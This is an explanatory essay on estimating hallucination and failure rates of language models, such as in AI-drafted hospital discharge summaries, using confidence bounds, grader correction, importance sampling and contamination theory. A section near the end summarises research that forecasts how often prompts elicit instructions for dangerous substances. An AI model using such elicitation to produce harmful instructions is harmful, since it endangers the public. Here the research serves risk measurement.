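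A model's token probabilities are the simplest signal to check, but they are a weak guide to whether an answer is confabulated. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B named Theodore Roosevelt, rather than William Howard Taft, as the 27th US president, and gave the tokens of its answer an average probability of about 0.95. Across all the questions, the average was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, with a large overlap.

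A more elaborate detector is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be correct. A probe's accuracy can be misleading because some questions are harder than others. Kazei trained one that was right 82.4% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B. A classifier given only features of the question, including a label for its expected difficulty, reached 80.0%, so nearly all of the probe's accuracy could be matched without using the model's internal activity.

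Llama 3.2 3B did better, with its probe beating the best question-only classifier by about 25 percentage points on PopQA, another set of factual questions. An internal signal of correctness can therefore be real in one model and almost absent in another, so a hospital would have to test for it in the model it uses.

### What the errors are divided by

Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 20. The wrong answers are 20% of all questions, 25% of the 80 it attempted, and 50% of the 40 it didn't answer correctly. Any of these figures could be called the "hallucination rate".

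The choice can change which model looks better. Kalai and colleagues compared the first two models below on SimpleQA. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are derived from the February 2026 experiment on the same questions, using the drop in each model's average score when each error is penalized one point. That drop equals the model's share of wrong answers.

| Model | Errors per question asked | Errors per attempt | Errors per question not answered correctly |
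|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77% | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 21% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 47% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 49% | 92% |

GPT-5-mini made the fewest errors per question because it abstained so often. When it did answer, it was wrong more often than GPT-5, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments may have used different prompts. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the error rate per attempted answer. The error rate per question asked matters more to whoever runs the system, because it shows how many false answers the system will give.

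The last column measures how a model behaves when it doesn't have the right answer, so it can be high even for an excellent model. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one has an error rate of 1% by the first two measures and 100% by the last.

These models date from 2025, and SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use or newer systems. Results also depend on whether a model could search the web. Without search, the score depends on what the model memorised in training, while with search, errors come from failed searches and misread pages. A rate measured under one condition is therefore a poor guide to the other.

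A long text is more likely to contain an error because it makes many claims. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a text with 50 claims has a 39.5% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of containing at least one error.

Real errors probably cluster, since one misunderstanding can cause errors in several sentences. The same rate per claim could mean that only 1% of texts are affected, if every error falls in a text that is wrong from beginning to end, or that half are, if no text contains more than one error. The hospital therefore can't work out from a rate per claim how many patients will get a faulty summary, so its graders were right to count drafts.

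### Errors made by the grader

A grader is a measuring instrument with two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the grader will on average flag

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

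Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of outputs. The corrected failure rate is 0.01/0.89, or 1.1%. Among 10,000 outputs, about 112 are faulty, and the grader catches 101 of them. It also flags 99 sound ones, so nearly half of its 200 flags are false alarms.

When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. With a specificity of 98.5% instead of 99%, the corrected rate falls to 0.6%. At 98% it is zero, because false alarms alone would explain every flag. A tester therefore must know the specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point, which takes a large sample of outputs known to be sound.

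Developers increasingly use language models as graders because human graders are slow and expensive. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this job. They took answers from a science forum on Reddit, had a model reverse a statement or swap a term in each, and kept the altered answers that human annotators confirmed were plausible but false. GPT-4o judged single answers correctly 67% of the time. When it had to pick the false answer from an original and its altered version, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

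GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones are probably better graders, but the result is a good reason to measure a grader's accuracy before relying on it. Human graders are imperfect too. When three annotators assessed the same 100 altered answers, any two of them agreed about 73% of the time.

Even a perfect grader will make mistakes if the reference answers are wrong. Kazei built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, to study when small models refuse and when they confabulate. An early version asked for the half-life of the muon, an unstable particle, and gave the answer as 2.197 microseconds, which is the muon's mean lifetime. The half-life is about 1.52 microseconds, so a model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

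A check caught that error, but others got through. A later automated audit used web search to check the answers to 400 questions about recent events. It flagged 22 questions as having a wrong reference answer or a false premise and another 43 as ambiguous, about 16% in all. Nobody has verified the audit, so some of its flags may be wrong.

ConfabQA also shows how much a result can change when only the grader changes. Qwen3-1.7B first graded its own 784 answers and marked 402 (51%) as wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with web search, then graded the same answers and marked 467 (60%) as wrong. The two agreed on 87% of the items. In 45 of the 102 disagreements, Qwen accepted an answer that Gemini rejected, often because the answer contained part of the correct one. In another 38, Qwen classified the answer as a refusal and Gemini classified it as a fabrication.

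The stricter grader may be wrong. Kazei had also used Gemini to generate the questions and their reference answers, so Gemini was partly checking its own work. While grading, it flagged only three questions as having false premises, far fewer than the later audit suggests. Agreement between two graders is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

### Clinicians who check medical notes

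The most direct way to check medical summaries is to have clinicians compare every sentence with its source. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) did this in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, using 450 notes that a language model had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. They recruited 50 doctors. Two reviewers checked each sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They classed an error as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, which is close to the hospital's definition of a serious invention.

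The reviewers found unsupported content in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. They rated 84 of these as major. Fabrications made up 43% of the 191, and negations made up 30%. Major errors were most common in the plan, the part of a note that sets out the next steps.

A rate of 1.47% per sentence means a much higher rate per note, because the average note had 29 sentences. The 450 notes contained 84 major errors, about one for every five notes. If these errors were spread independently over the sentences, about 17% of the notes would contain at least one.

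The pooled figure also mixes good and bad versions of the software. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 consultations. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from that list. This produced 25 major errors in 25 notes, nearly a third of the study's total. One of the better prompts produced one major error, compared with four for an earlier version of it, but a difference of three errors in 25 notes could easily be luck.

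The study probably covers fewer patients than its size suggests. The transcripts contained 49,590 sentences in total, exactly 18 times 2,755, so the team seems to have used the same 25 consultations in every experiment. This makes sense for comparing prompts, but it provides limited evidence of how the software would handle other patients.

Omissions were the larger problem. The reviewers found 1,712 relevant transcript sentences that the notes left out, and 286 of these omissions were major, more than three times the number of major inventions. The 3.45% omission rate can't be compared directly with the 1.47% invention rate, because the first is a share of transcript sentences and the second a share of note sentences. The hospital's test didn't cover omissions, which may be the more common danger.

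Asgari and colleagues write that their best versions made fewer major errors than people do in their own notes. They cite an estimate that people make at least one error and four omissions per note. The study behind that estimate didn't assess the errors' effect on patient safety, so it can't show how many were major, and the comparison is weak evidence. The preprint lists every author as affiliated with Tortus AI, a London company, and the team was testing its own software. None of this makes the counts wrong, but an independent group should repeat them.

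Published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries. The low end matches the figure from Asgari and colleagues. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* reviews 11 studies on dementia care, only two of which had counted hallucinations or errors.

Some researchers ask clinicians for ratings instead. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, clinicians rated model-written notes an average of 4.52 out of 5 for correctness and physicians' notes 4.90. This suggests that the physicians' notes were more accurate, but readers can't tell from an average rating how many drugs the model invented.

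The hospital's result of no serious inventions in 1,000 drafts is surprisingly good by comparison. Even the prompt with one major error in 25 notes would produce about 40 in 1,000 if that rate held. The hospital's model may be newer, and a written record may be easier to summarise than a conversation. But its graders may also have missed some errors. If three drafts had contained an invention, graders who caught 90% of inventions would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing all three, and graders who caught half would have had a 1 in 8 chance.

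The correction formula doesn't help here, because with no false alarms it corrects an observed rate of zero to zero at any sensitivity. The hospital could measure the graders' sensitivity by planting invented statements in some drafts without telling them which ones. If the graders found 90 of 100 planted errors, their sensitivity would be about 90% for errors of that kind. It could be lower for the model's own inventions, which may fit the rest of the record better than anything the staff would think to plant.

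## What a finite sample of tests can establish

Suppose the hospital's graders missed nothing and its 1,000 records were independent random draws from the *operational profile*, meaning the inputs the software will receive in use, in the same proportions. Even under these generous assumptions, the clean result is compatible with a few hundred seriously wrong summaries a year.

### When every case passes

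The failure rate, p, is the probability that the draft for a randomly drawn record contains a serious invention. One draft is free of serious inventions with probability 1 − p, and n independent drafts are all free of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The *upper confidence bound* is the largest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a chosen confidence level. For 95% confidence and no failures, it is the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

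(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 clean records, the bound is 0.299%. At that rate the software would produce 299 bad summaries per 100,000 on average, and the number in any one year would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 17.

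The same formula gives the chance that a system with a known failure rate passes the hospital's test.

| True failure rate | Bad summaries per 100,000 | Chance of 1,000 clean drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 300 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 99% |

Passing the test is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100. But software that will produce 100 bad summaries a year passes more than a third of the time, and the test can hardly distinguish the cases in the last two rows.

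The 95% bound means that a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above 0.3%. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%, which would require a *prior*, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the test. If the hospital starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the 95% bound hardly changes, and the chance that the next m drafts are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). That is about one half for another 1,000 drafts and about 1% for next year's 100,000. This uniform prior is probably too pessimistic for software that a hospital would consider using, since it treats a 90% failure rate as no less likely than a 1% rate, but a more optimistic answer would need evidence other than the test.

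Demonstrating a lower error rate takes a much larger test. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need 29,956 clean cases. If a clinician takes 20 minutes to compare each draft with its record, the review would take about 10,000 hours. To show that the software will produce fewer than one bad summary a year on average, the hospital would need nearly 300,000 clean cases, or three years' worth of discharges.

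Good software can also fail such a test by chance. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the 1 in 10,000 the hospital wants to show, there would be a 26% chance of at least one failure in 29,956 cases. A plan that allows one failure needs about 47,400 cases. The hospital has to choose its plan before it starts, because extending a test only after a failure gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

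### When some cases fail

If the graders had found three bad drafts among the 1,000, the best estimate of the failure rate would be 0.3%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.06% to 0.87%. The lower end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of three or more failures, and the upper end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. Many statistics programs also leave 2.5% at each end when a test of 1,000 finds no failures, which is why they report an upper limit of 0.37% instead of 0.30%. For the hospital, the interval from 0.06% to 0.87% is about 60 to 870 bad summaries a year.

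People who test language models usually compute error bars more simply, if they report them at all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the standard error from the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. For a share p of n cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For three failures in 1,000, this gives −0.04% to 0.64%, which includes impossible negative rates and has an upper limit well below the exact one. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%, which wrongly implies that the test proved the hospital's software never fails.

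Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the simple method for small tests. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3 to 100 questions each, so they knew the true success rate behind every set. With 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval, which stays between 0 and 1, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior.

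The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Bowyer and colleagues accept the simple method for tests with thousands of questions, and Miller presents it as a method for large samples. However, a thousand cases can still be too few when failures are rare. If the hospital's true rate were 0.1%, all 1,000 drafts would be clean in 37% of tests, and the simple interval would then have zero width. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval to the exact one, which tends to be wider than necessary, but the extra width seems tolerable for a safety claim.

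### Questions that share a source

All of these formulas count independent cases, and many test sets have fewer of those than they appear to. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, ten about each of 100 documents. If a model misreads a document, it may get several of the ten questions wrong for the same reason. The correlation ρ measures how alike the results from one document are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if all ten always pass or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, where m is the number of questions per document:

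design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 1,000 questions provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. If all of them passed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.1% instead of 0.3%. This bound is rough, because the design effect describes the spread of an average, and ρ can't be estimated from a test with no failures. Counting documents is safer. If 100 independently drawn documents produced no failures, then at 95% confidence no more than about 3% of documents would produce any failure on ten such questions.

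Correlations in real tests can be large. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a set of questions about passages of text. The test therefore provided about as much information as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On MGSM, which asks the same school mathematics problems in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the design effect against repeated draws from two test collections. GSM-Symbolic consists of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. The correlation within a template was 0.74, so a second version of a problem added little information. The score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten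 templates. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score about half the time. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the correlation within a software project was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave an estimate about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random.

The textbook formula still underestimated the growth in the spread on GSM-Symbolic by 13% to 21%, because the collection is small and the comparison test already used a large share of its templates. Qiu also found that a test with very few sources can't give a reliable estimate of its own correlation, so the estimate has to come from earlier tests or a pilot study.

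Whether the hospital's records are independent depends on how it chose them. If it drew them at random from all discharges, they are independent even if some wards are much harder than others. If it first picked five wards and took 200 records from each, a correlation of just 0.02 within wards would make the 1,000 records only about as informative as 200 independent ones.

### Repeated drafts of one record

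Generating ten drafts for each of 100 records would also give the graders 1,000 drafts to read. It would be much weaker evidence, and Miller's analysis explains why. He splits the variance of a score into a part B that comes from differences between questions and a part W that comes from the model's random draws on the same question. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

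(B + W/K)/n

Collecting more answers per question shrinks only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, even unlimited repetition removes only two thirds of the variance. If the hospital's graders can do only a fixed number of readings, N = nK, the variance becomes (K × B + W)/N, which is lowest when K is 1. One draft per new record is therefore the best use of the graders' time, unless a second draft of a record they have already read is much quicker to check.

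How much a test loses by generating repeated drafts from fewer records depends on whether the errors are persistent or unstable. Suppose that 1 record in 500 contains something that makes the model invent a prescription every time, and that all other records are harmless. A test on 1,000 records has an 86% chance of including at least one bad record. A test on 100 records has an 18% chance, however many drafts the hospital generates from each. If instead every record carries the same 1 in 500 risk on every run, ten drafts from each of 100 records are as likely to reveal an invention as one draft from each of 1,000 records.

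The hospital's graders read only one draft per record, which gives an unbiased estimate of the overall rate because the software will also write only one draft per patient in use. Repeated drafts are useful for finding out which records are risky.

Lowering the temperature would make repeated drafts agree, but Miller advises against lowering it just to reduce the variance, because that changes the system being tested. In one of his examples with true-or-false questions, greedy decoding removes the random variation but triples the variance between questions. The hospital should test at the temperature it will use.

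### Failure rates too low to test for

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

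The two NASA researchers also examined ways around the problem. Some engineers hoped to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If the fitted trend held, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

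Other engineers proposed having three teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers may make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that a test short enough to be practical could miss all such joint failures even when they are far too common to meet the target.

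Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. The hospital's software is a little like this, since a model can draft 100,000 summaries in far less than a year. But as they also note, someone still has to check whether each output is right, and for discharge summaries this takes the most time.

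In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued that the dependability requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood wrote that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

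Testing is rarely the only evidence of a system's reliability. Engineers also know how the system was built, how similar systems have performed and which failures its design excludes. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) accept that more supporting evidence should raise confidence in a claim about reliability, but add that it will rarely remove all doubt. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) states that such claims must be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

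For example, the hospital could have ordinary code, instead of the model, copy the drug list from the record into the summary. Inspecting that code would then be better evidence against invented entries in the list than reading any number of drafts. The model could still invent a prescription in the free text, so the hospital would have to test that part as before.

Prior evidence can support a claim that testing alone can't establish, but the claim is only as reliable as that evidence. Suppose the hospital's prior evidence suggests that the failure rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, with equal probability. After 1,000 clean drafts, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to just 52%. If the prior evidence is misleading, the test is very unlikely to reveal it.

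### Steering the test towards failures

Testers can sometimes estimate a failure rate with fewer runs by choosing inputs on which the system is likely to fail and then correcting for that choice, a technique called *importance sampling*. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or 10 failures per million inputs. Measuring a failure rate that low with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million runs of ordinary random testing.

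The Carnegie Mellon team tested three fairly small models on nine templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers. Each model answered a problem several times and failed if the majority answer was wrong or there was a tie. The failures were surprisingly concentrated. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. When asked for two sevenths of 84 golf balls, the model answered 12 instead of 24. On another template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from problems with a ratio of teaspoons of sugar to 1 cup of water, because the model converted the cup into teaspoons when the problem didn't call for it.

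A simplified example shows how importance sampling uses this. Suppose the fraction 2/7 appears in 1% of all problems, the model fails on 1% of those, and it never fails on the rest. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so a random test of 10,000 problems finds about one failure. If the tester instead puts 2/7 into half of the problems, 5,000 of them contain it and about 50 fail. Problems with 2/7 are 50 times as common in this test as they are among all problems, so each failure counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The weighted total is again about one failure in 10,000, but the estimate is much more precise because it rests on about 50 observed failures.

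The tester doesn't know in advance that 2/7 is the troublesome value. The team found such values with the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Start by drawing every name and number in the template with equal probability.
2. Run the model on a batch of problems and collect the failures.
3. Make the values that appear in the failures somewhat more likely, and draw a new batch.
4. After ten rounds, mix the result with the original uniform distribution, so that no problem has a zero chance of selection.

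The mixing in the last step matters because the estimate would leave out any failures the sampling never reaches, and no one could tell from the results that they were missing.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, Kim, Gu and colleagues reached the same precision as random sampling with 156 times fewer runs. The largest gain for any other pair of model and template was about 17-fold, many were below 5-fold, and a few pairs did no better than random sampling. The 156-fold gain also depended on a vote among 16 answers. With votes among four answers, the same model on the same template gained almost nothing. Voting removes many unstable errors, and the persistent ones that remain tend to be concentrated on particular inputs, whereas a hospital that uses a single draft per patient has both kinds of error.

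The method has two requirements that the hospital can't meet. First, the tester must know which inputs are possible and how likely each one is, and must be able to generate any of them on demand. That is easy for a template with a few slots, where a program can also work out the correct answer, but patient records have no such slots. Second, the tester must find some failures to learn from. If a batch contains none, the sampling distribution doesn't change. Kim, Gu and colleagues left out pairs of models and templates with too few failures for a reliable estimate. When a model had no failures in a million runs, they reported an exact binomial bound, as the hospital would.

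The hospital could still use a cruder version. If it suspects that records with missing medication lists cause most inventions, and knows that they make up 5% of discharges, it can test many more of them and give each one less weight. A wrong guess would waste some of the graders' time, but the estimate would still be unbiased if every kind of record had some chance of selection and the weights were right.

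### Forecasting from near misses

Even when a test finds no failures, some of its prompts may have had a chance of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each prompt and call it the *elicitation probability*. A larger set of prompts will usually include one with a higher elicitation probability than any in the test, and they try to predict how much higher.

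One forecasting method estimates each test prompt's probability of producing the unwanted output, then fits a line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale. The fit assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability, −ln p, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has −ln p = 8, or p = 0.03%, and the worst of 1,000 has −ln p = 4, or p = 1.8%. If −ln p keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce the unwanted output 14% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 will do so 37% of the time.

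Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this kind of forecast on prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, they came that close in 72% of cases. Their forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts, were too low 72% of the time.

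A forecast within a factor of ten is useful to a developer who wants early warning of a problem, but it is weaker than the binomial bound because it requires an additional assumption. The rule of three holds for any independent sample, while the forecast is reliable only if the highest probabilities keep following the same line beyond the measured range. The largest extrapolation in the study was about a thousandfold. The forecast by Jones and colleagues and the binomial bound both assume that the prompts in the test and in use come from the same distribution.

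Unlike importance sampling, this method doesn't need a complete description of the input space or any actual failures, but it does require measuring very small probabilities for individual prompts. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities. A serious invention in a discharge summary can take too many forms to list, so the hospital would have to generate many drafts from each record and count the bad ones. Jones and colleagues did something similar in a smaller experiment, with at least 100 answers per prompt and a keyword search as the grader. At 100 drafts for each of its 1,000 records, the hospital would have to grade 100,000 drafts, as many as the software will write in a year. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a more efficient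 way to estimate each prompt's risk before making this kind of forecast.

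## Why a test result may not hold for new inputs

The 0.3% upper bound on the hospital's failure rate depends on the assumption that the 1,000 test records resemble those of the patients it will discharge next year, and nobody there has checked this. Without some such assumption, the clean result proves only that the software wrote acceptable drafts for those 1,000 records.

Two programs could pass a test with identical drafts for all the test records, even if one writes correct summaries for all other patients and the other invents a prescription for each of them. The test results alone cannot distinguish these programs, but random sampling can help rule out the second. If the hospital draws its records at random after the developer has finished the software, a program that fails on most patients will almost certainly fail on some of the records drawn. The conclusion then depends on how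 the hospital chose the records and on next year's patients coming from the same source.

For an open-ended chatbot, even the source of inputs is hard to define. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that writing down a probability distribution over possible conversations doesn't establish that future conversations will follow it. What a user types next depends on the model's last answer, the design of the interface and the user's own aims. They argue that an average score can't serve as a guarantee without a good reason to think that the test conversations represent the later ones.

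### The wrong mix of patients

Suppose the software makes a serious error for 0.02% of routine patients and 5% of unusual ones, such as people with a rare disease or with records from several hospitals. The staff who assembled the test preferred records that were complete and easy to check, so unusual patients made up only 1% of the test records, compared with 10% of all discharges.

| | Serious error rate | Share of test records | Share of discharges | Bad summaries a year |
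|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine patients | 0.02% | 99% | 90% | 18 |
| Unusual patients | 5% | 1% | 10% | 500 |

With the test mix, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.02% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.07%. At that rate, 1,000 records have about an even chance of producing no serious errors, so the hospital's clean result isn't surprising. With the real mix, the rate is 0.90 × 0.02% + 0.10 × 5%, or 0.518%, which means 518 bad summaries a year. The test seemed to show, with 95% confidence, that there would be no more than 299.

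The bound was calculated correctly, but it applied to a population with few unusual patients. If the hospital had drawn its records from the real mix of patients, the software would have had only a 0.6% chance of passing.

The test contained about ten unusual patients. Ten clean drafts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, so the hospital had learned very little about the group that accounts for 500 of the 518 bad summaries. Testing more records in the same proportions wouldn't solve the problem. With 100,000 records, the hospital would probably get an estimate between 0.05% and 0.09%, which is precise but about seven times too low.

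The failure rate in use is the average of the failure rates on each kind of input, weighted by each kind's share of the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, concludes that reliability belongs to a system together with a particular group of users. Two hospitals that run identical software can have very different failure rates because they treat different patients. They may also disagree about what counts as a failure.

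Zhao gives an example from an earlier evaluation, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. The expected score is about 87% if nine in ten of a user's questions resemble the first set, and about 59% if nine in ten resemble the second. These proportions are illustrative, since the evaluation didn't measure what real users ask.

### Finding faults and estimating a failure rate

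A hospital worried about unusual patients could test more of their records. With 59 such records, it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one serious error. But the failure rate in this test would be about 5%, nearly ten times the rate in use.

Zhao distinguishes *debug testing* from *acceptance testing*. In debug testing, people choose hard or suspicious cases to find failures, so that developers can repair the causes. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in service and ask whether the evidence supports a claim about the remaining risk. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, in which an instructor makes a learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving exam.

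The number of faults that debug testing finds is a poor guide to reliability. In Adams's classic study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use on average. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, or one every 50 years. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A developer could therefore fix a long list of faults and leave the failure rate for users almost unchanged.

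Zhao considers many language-model benchmarks closer to debug testing because they use difficult questions chosen to expose weaknesses. This is reasonable for comparing models or finding things to improve. But a benchmark score alone doesn't show how often a model will be wrong for a particular user. A model that gets half of SimpleQA wrong may be wrong far less often for a user with ordinary questions, or more often for one with obscure questions.

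One test can both find failures and estimate how often they occur if the testers correct for their choice of cases, as in importance sampling. The hospital could include a disproportionate number of unusual patients in the test, pass the bad drafts to the developer and still estimate the overall failure rate, but only if it knows which patients are unusual and how many of them it treats.

### When the model may have trained on the test

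A random sample can still mislead if the developer trained the model on it, a problem called *contamination*. Developers train large models on much of the public internet, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. Questions can also leak when testers send them to a company's servers and the company later uses them for training.

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what a tester can still learn if the developer had every test case, with its correct answer, before finishing the model. The tester sees only the model's outputs on those cases. The main negative result comes from comparing two models:

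1. Both models give the right answer to every input in the test.
2. On all other inputs, one model is always right and the other always wrong.
3. Their outputs on the test are identical, so any scoring method gives them the same estimated error rate.
4. Their true error rates differ by u, the probability that an input in use is missing from the test. The estimate must therefore be wrong by at least u/2 for one of them.

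If 80% of real inputs are missing from the test, for example, the true error rates are 0% and 80%. Even the safest estimate, 40%, is off by 40 percentage points for both models. These models resemble the earlier pair of programs, but random sampling no longer rules out the bad one, because the developer could have fitted it to the sample after the draw.

A method can therefore be accurate for every possible model only if a limited set of inputs has nearly all the probability. Talwar calls such a distribution *amenable*. Let a_t be the total probability of all inputs except the t most common. The distribution is amenable if a_t approaches zero as t grows. For yes-or-no questions that a grader marks right or wrong, by the theorem, a method can have an average error of at most e on k test cases only if a_k is at most 2e. For an average error of at most 5 percentage points with 1,000 cases, the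 1,000 most common inputs must make up at least 90% of use.

Talwar also proves the converse. If the distribution is amenable, a tester can get an accurate estimate from a large enough sample, even if the model has memorised the sample. The estimate is still accurate because the sample then covers nearly all the inputs that users will send.

Talwar gives the example of a chatbot in a transit agency's app. Many passengers will ask how much a monthly pass costs, so the chatbot has to answer correctly, even if the question appears many times in its training data. A tester who removed the question to avoid contamination would make the test less useful. Speech software is similar, because a fairly small vocabulary covers most of what people say. In one collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, nearly 93% were among the 10,000 most common words.

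However, a test that uses contaminated cases needs more cases as the number of common inputs grows, whereas a fresh random sample can stay the same size.

Unlike questions about a monthly pass, patient records are almost all different, so a contaminated test would be nearly useless to the hospital. Its records are private, so the developer probably never trained on them. But staff could contaminate the test by accident if they kept rewriting the prompt until the same 1,000 records produced clean drafts. The prompt would then fit those records, and the hospital would need new ones for the final test.

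### What further queries add

If a tester can run the model on new inputs and have clinicians or other experts supply the correct answers, the inputs form a fresh test and the usual estimates work again for any distribution. Correct answers are expensive, but Talwar shows that new inputs are sometimes enough without them, thanks to *self-correction*, a technique from the theory of program testing.

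Suppose a model is asked to multiply whole numbers by 7. It does this correctly for the numbers in a public test but multiplies all other numbers by 8. For the test input 12, it correctly answers 84. The tester picks a random number, say 1,005, and runs the model on 1,005 and on 1,017, which is 12 more. The two results should differ by 84, but the model gives 8,040 and 8,136, which differ by 96. The tester has found an error without needing a correct answer for either new number.

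This works because a known rule connects the answers to different inputs. Talwar's examples are all mathematical functions with such a rule, and the tester still needs enough solved cases to identify the right function. No such rule connects one patient's discharge summary with another's, so the hospital still needs clinicians to check new drafts.

### How much the test never touched

Even with fresh records, the hospital should estimate how many of next year's patients will be unlike anyone in the test. It can do this roughly with the Good-Turing estimate described earlier. Marcel Böhme applied this kind of estimate to automated software testing by treating each behaviour of a program as a species. If testers have seen many behaviours only once, further testing will probably reveal new ones.

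The hospital could sort its 1,000 records by ward and main diagnosis. Suppose 120 of them are each the only record of their kind. Then an estimated 12% of new patients, or about 12,000 a year, will belong to kinds missing from the test. The software may still work for these patients, but the hospital is relying on drafts for other kinds of patients.

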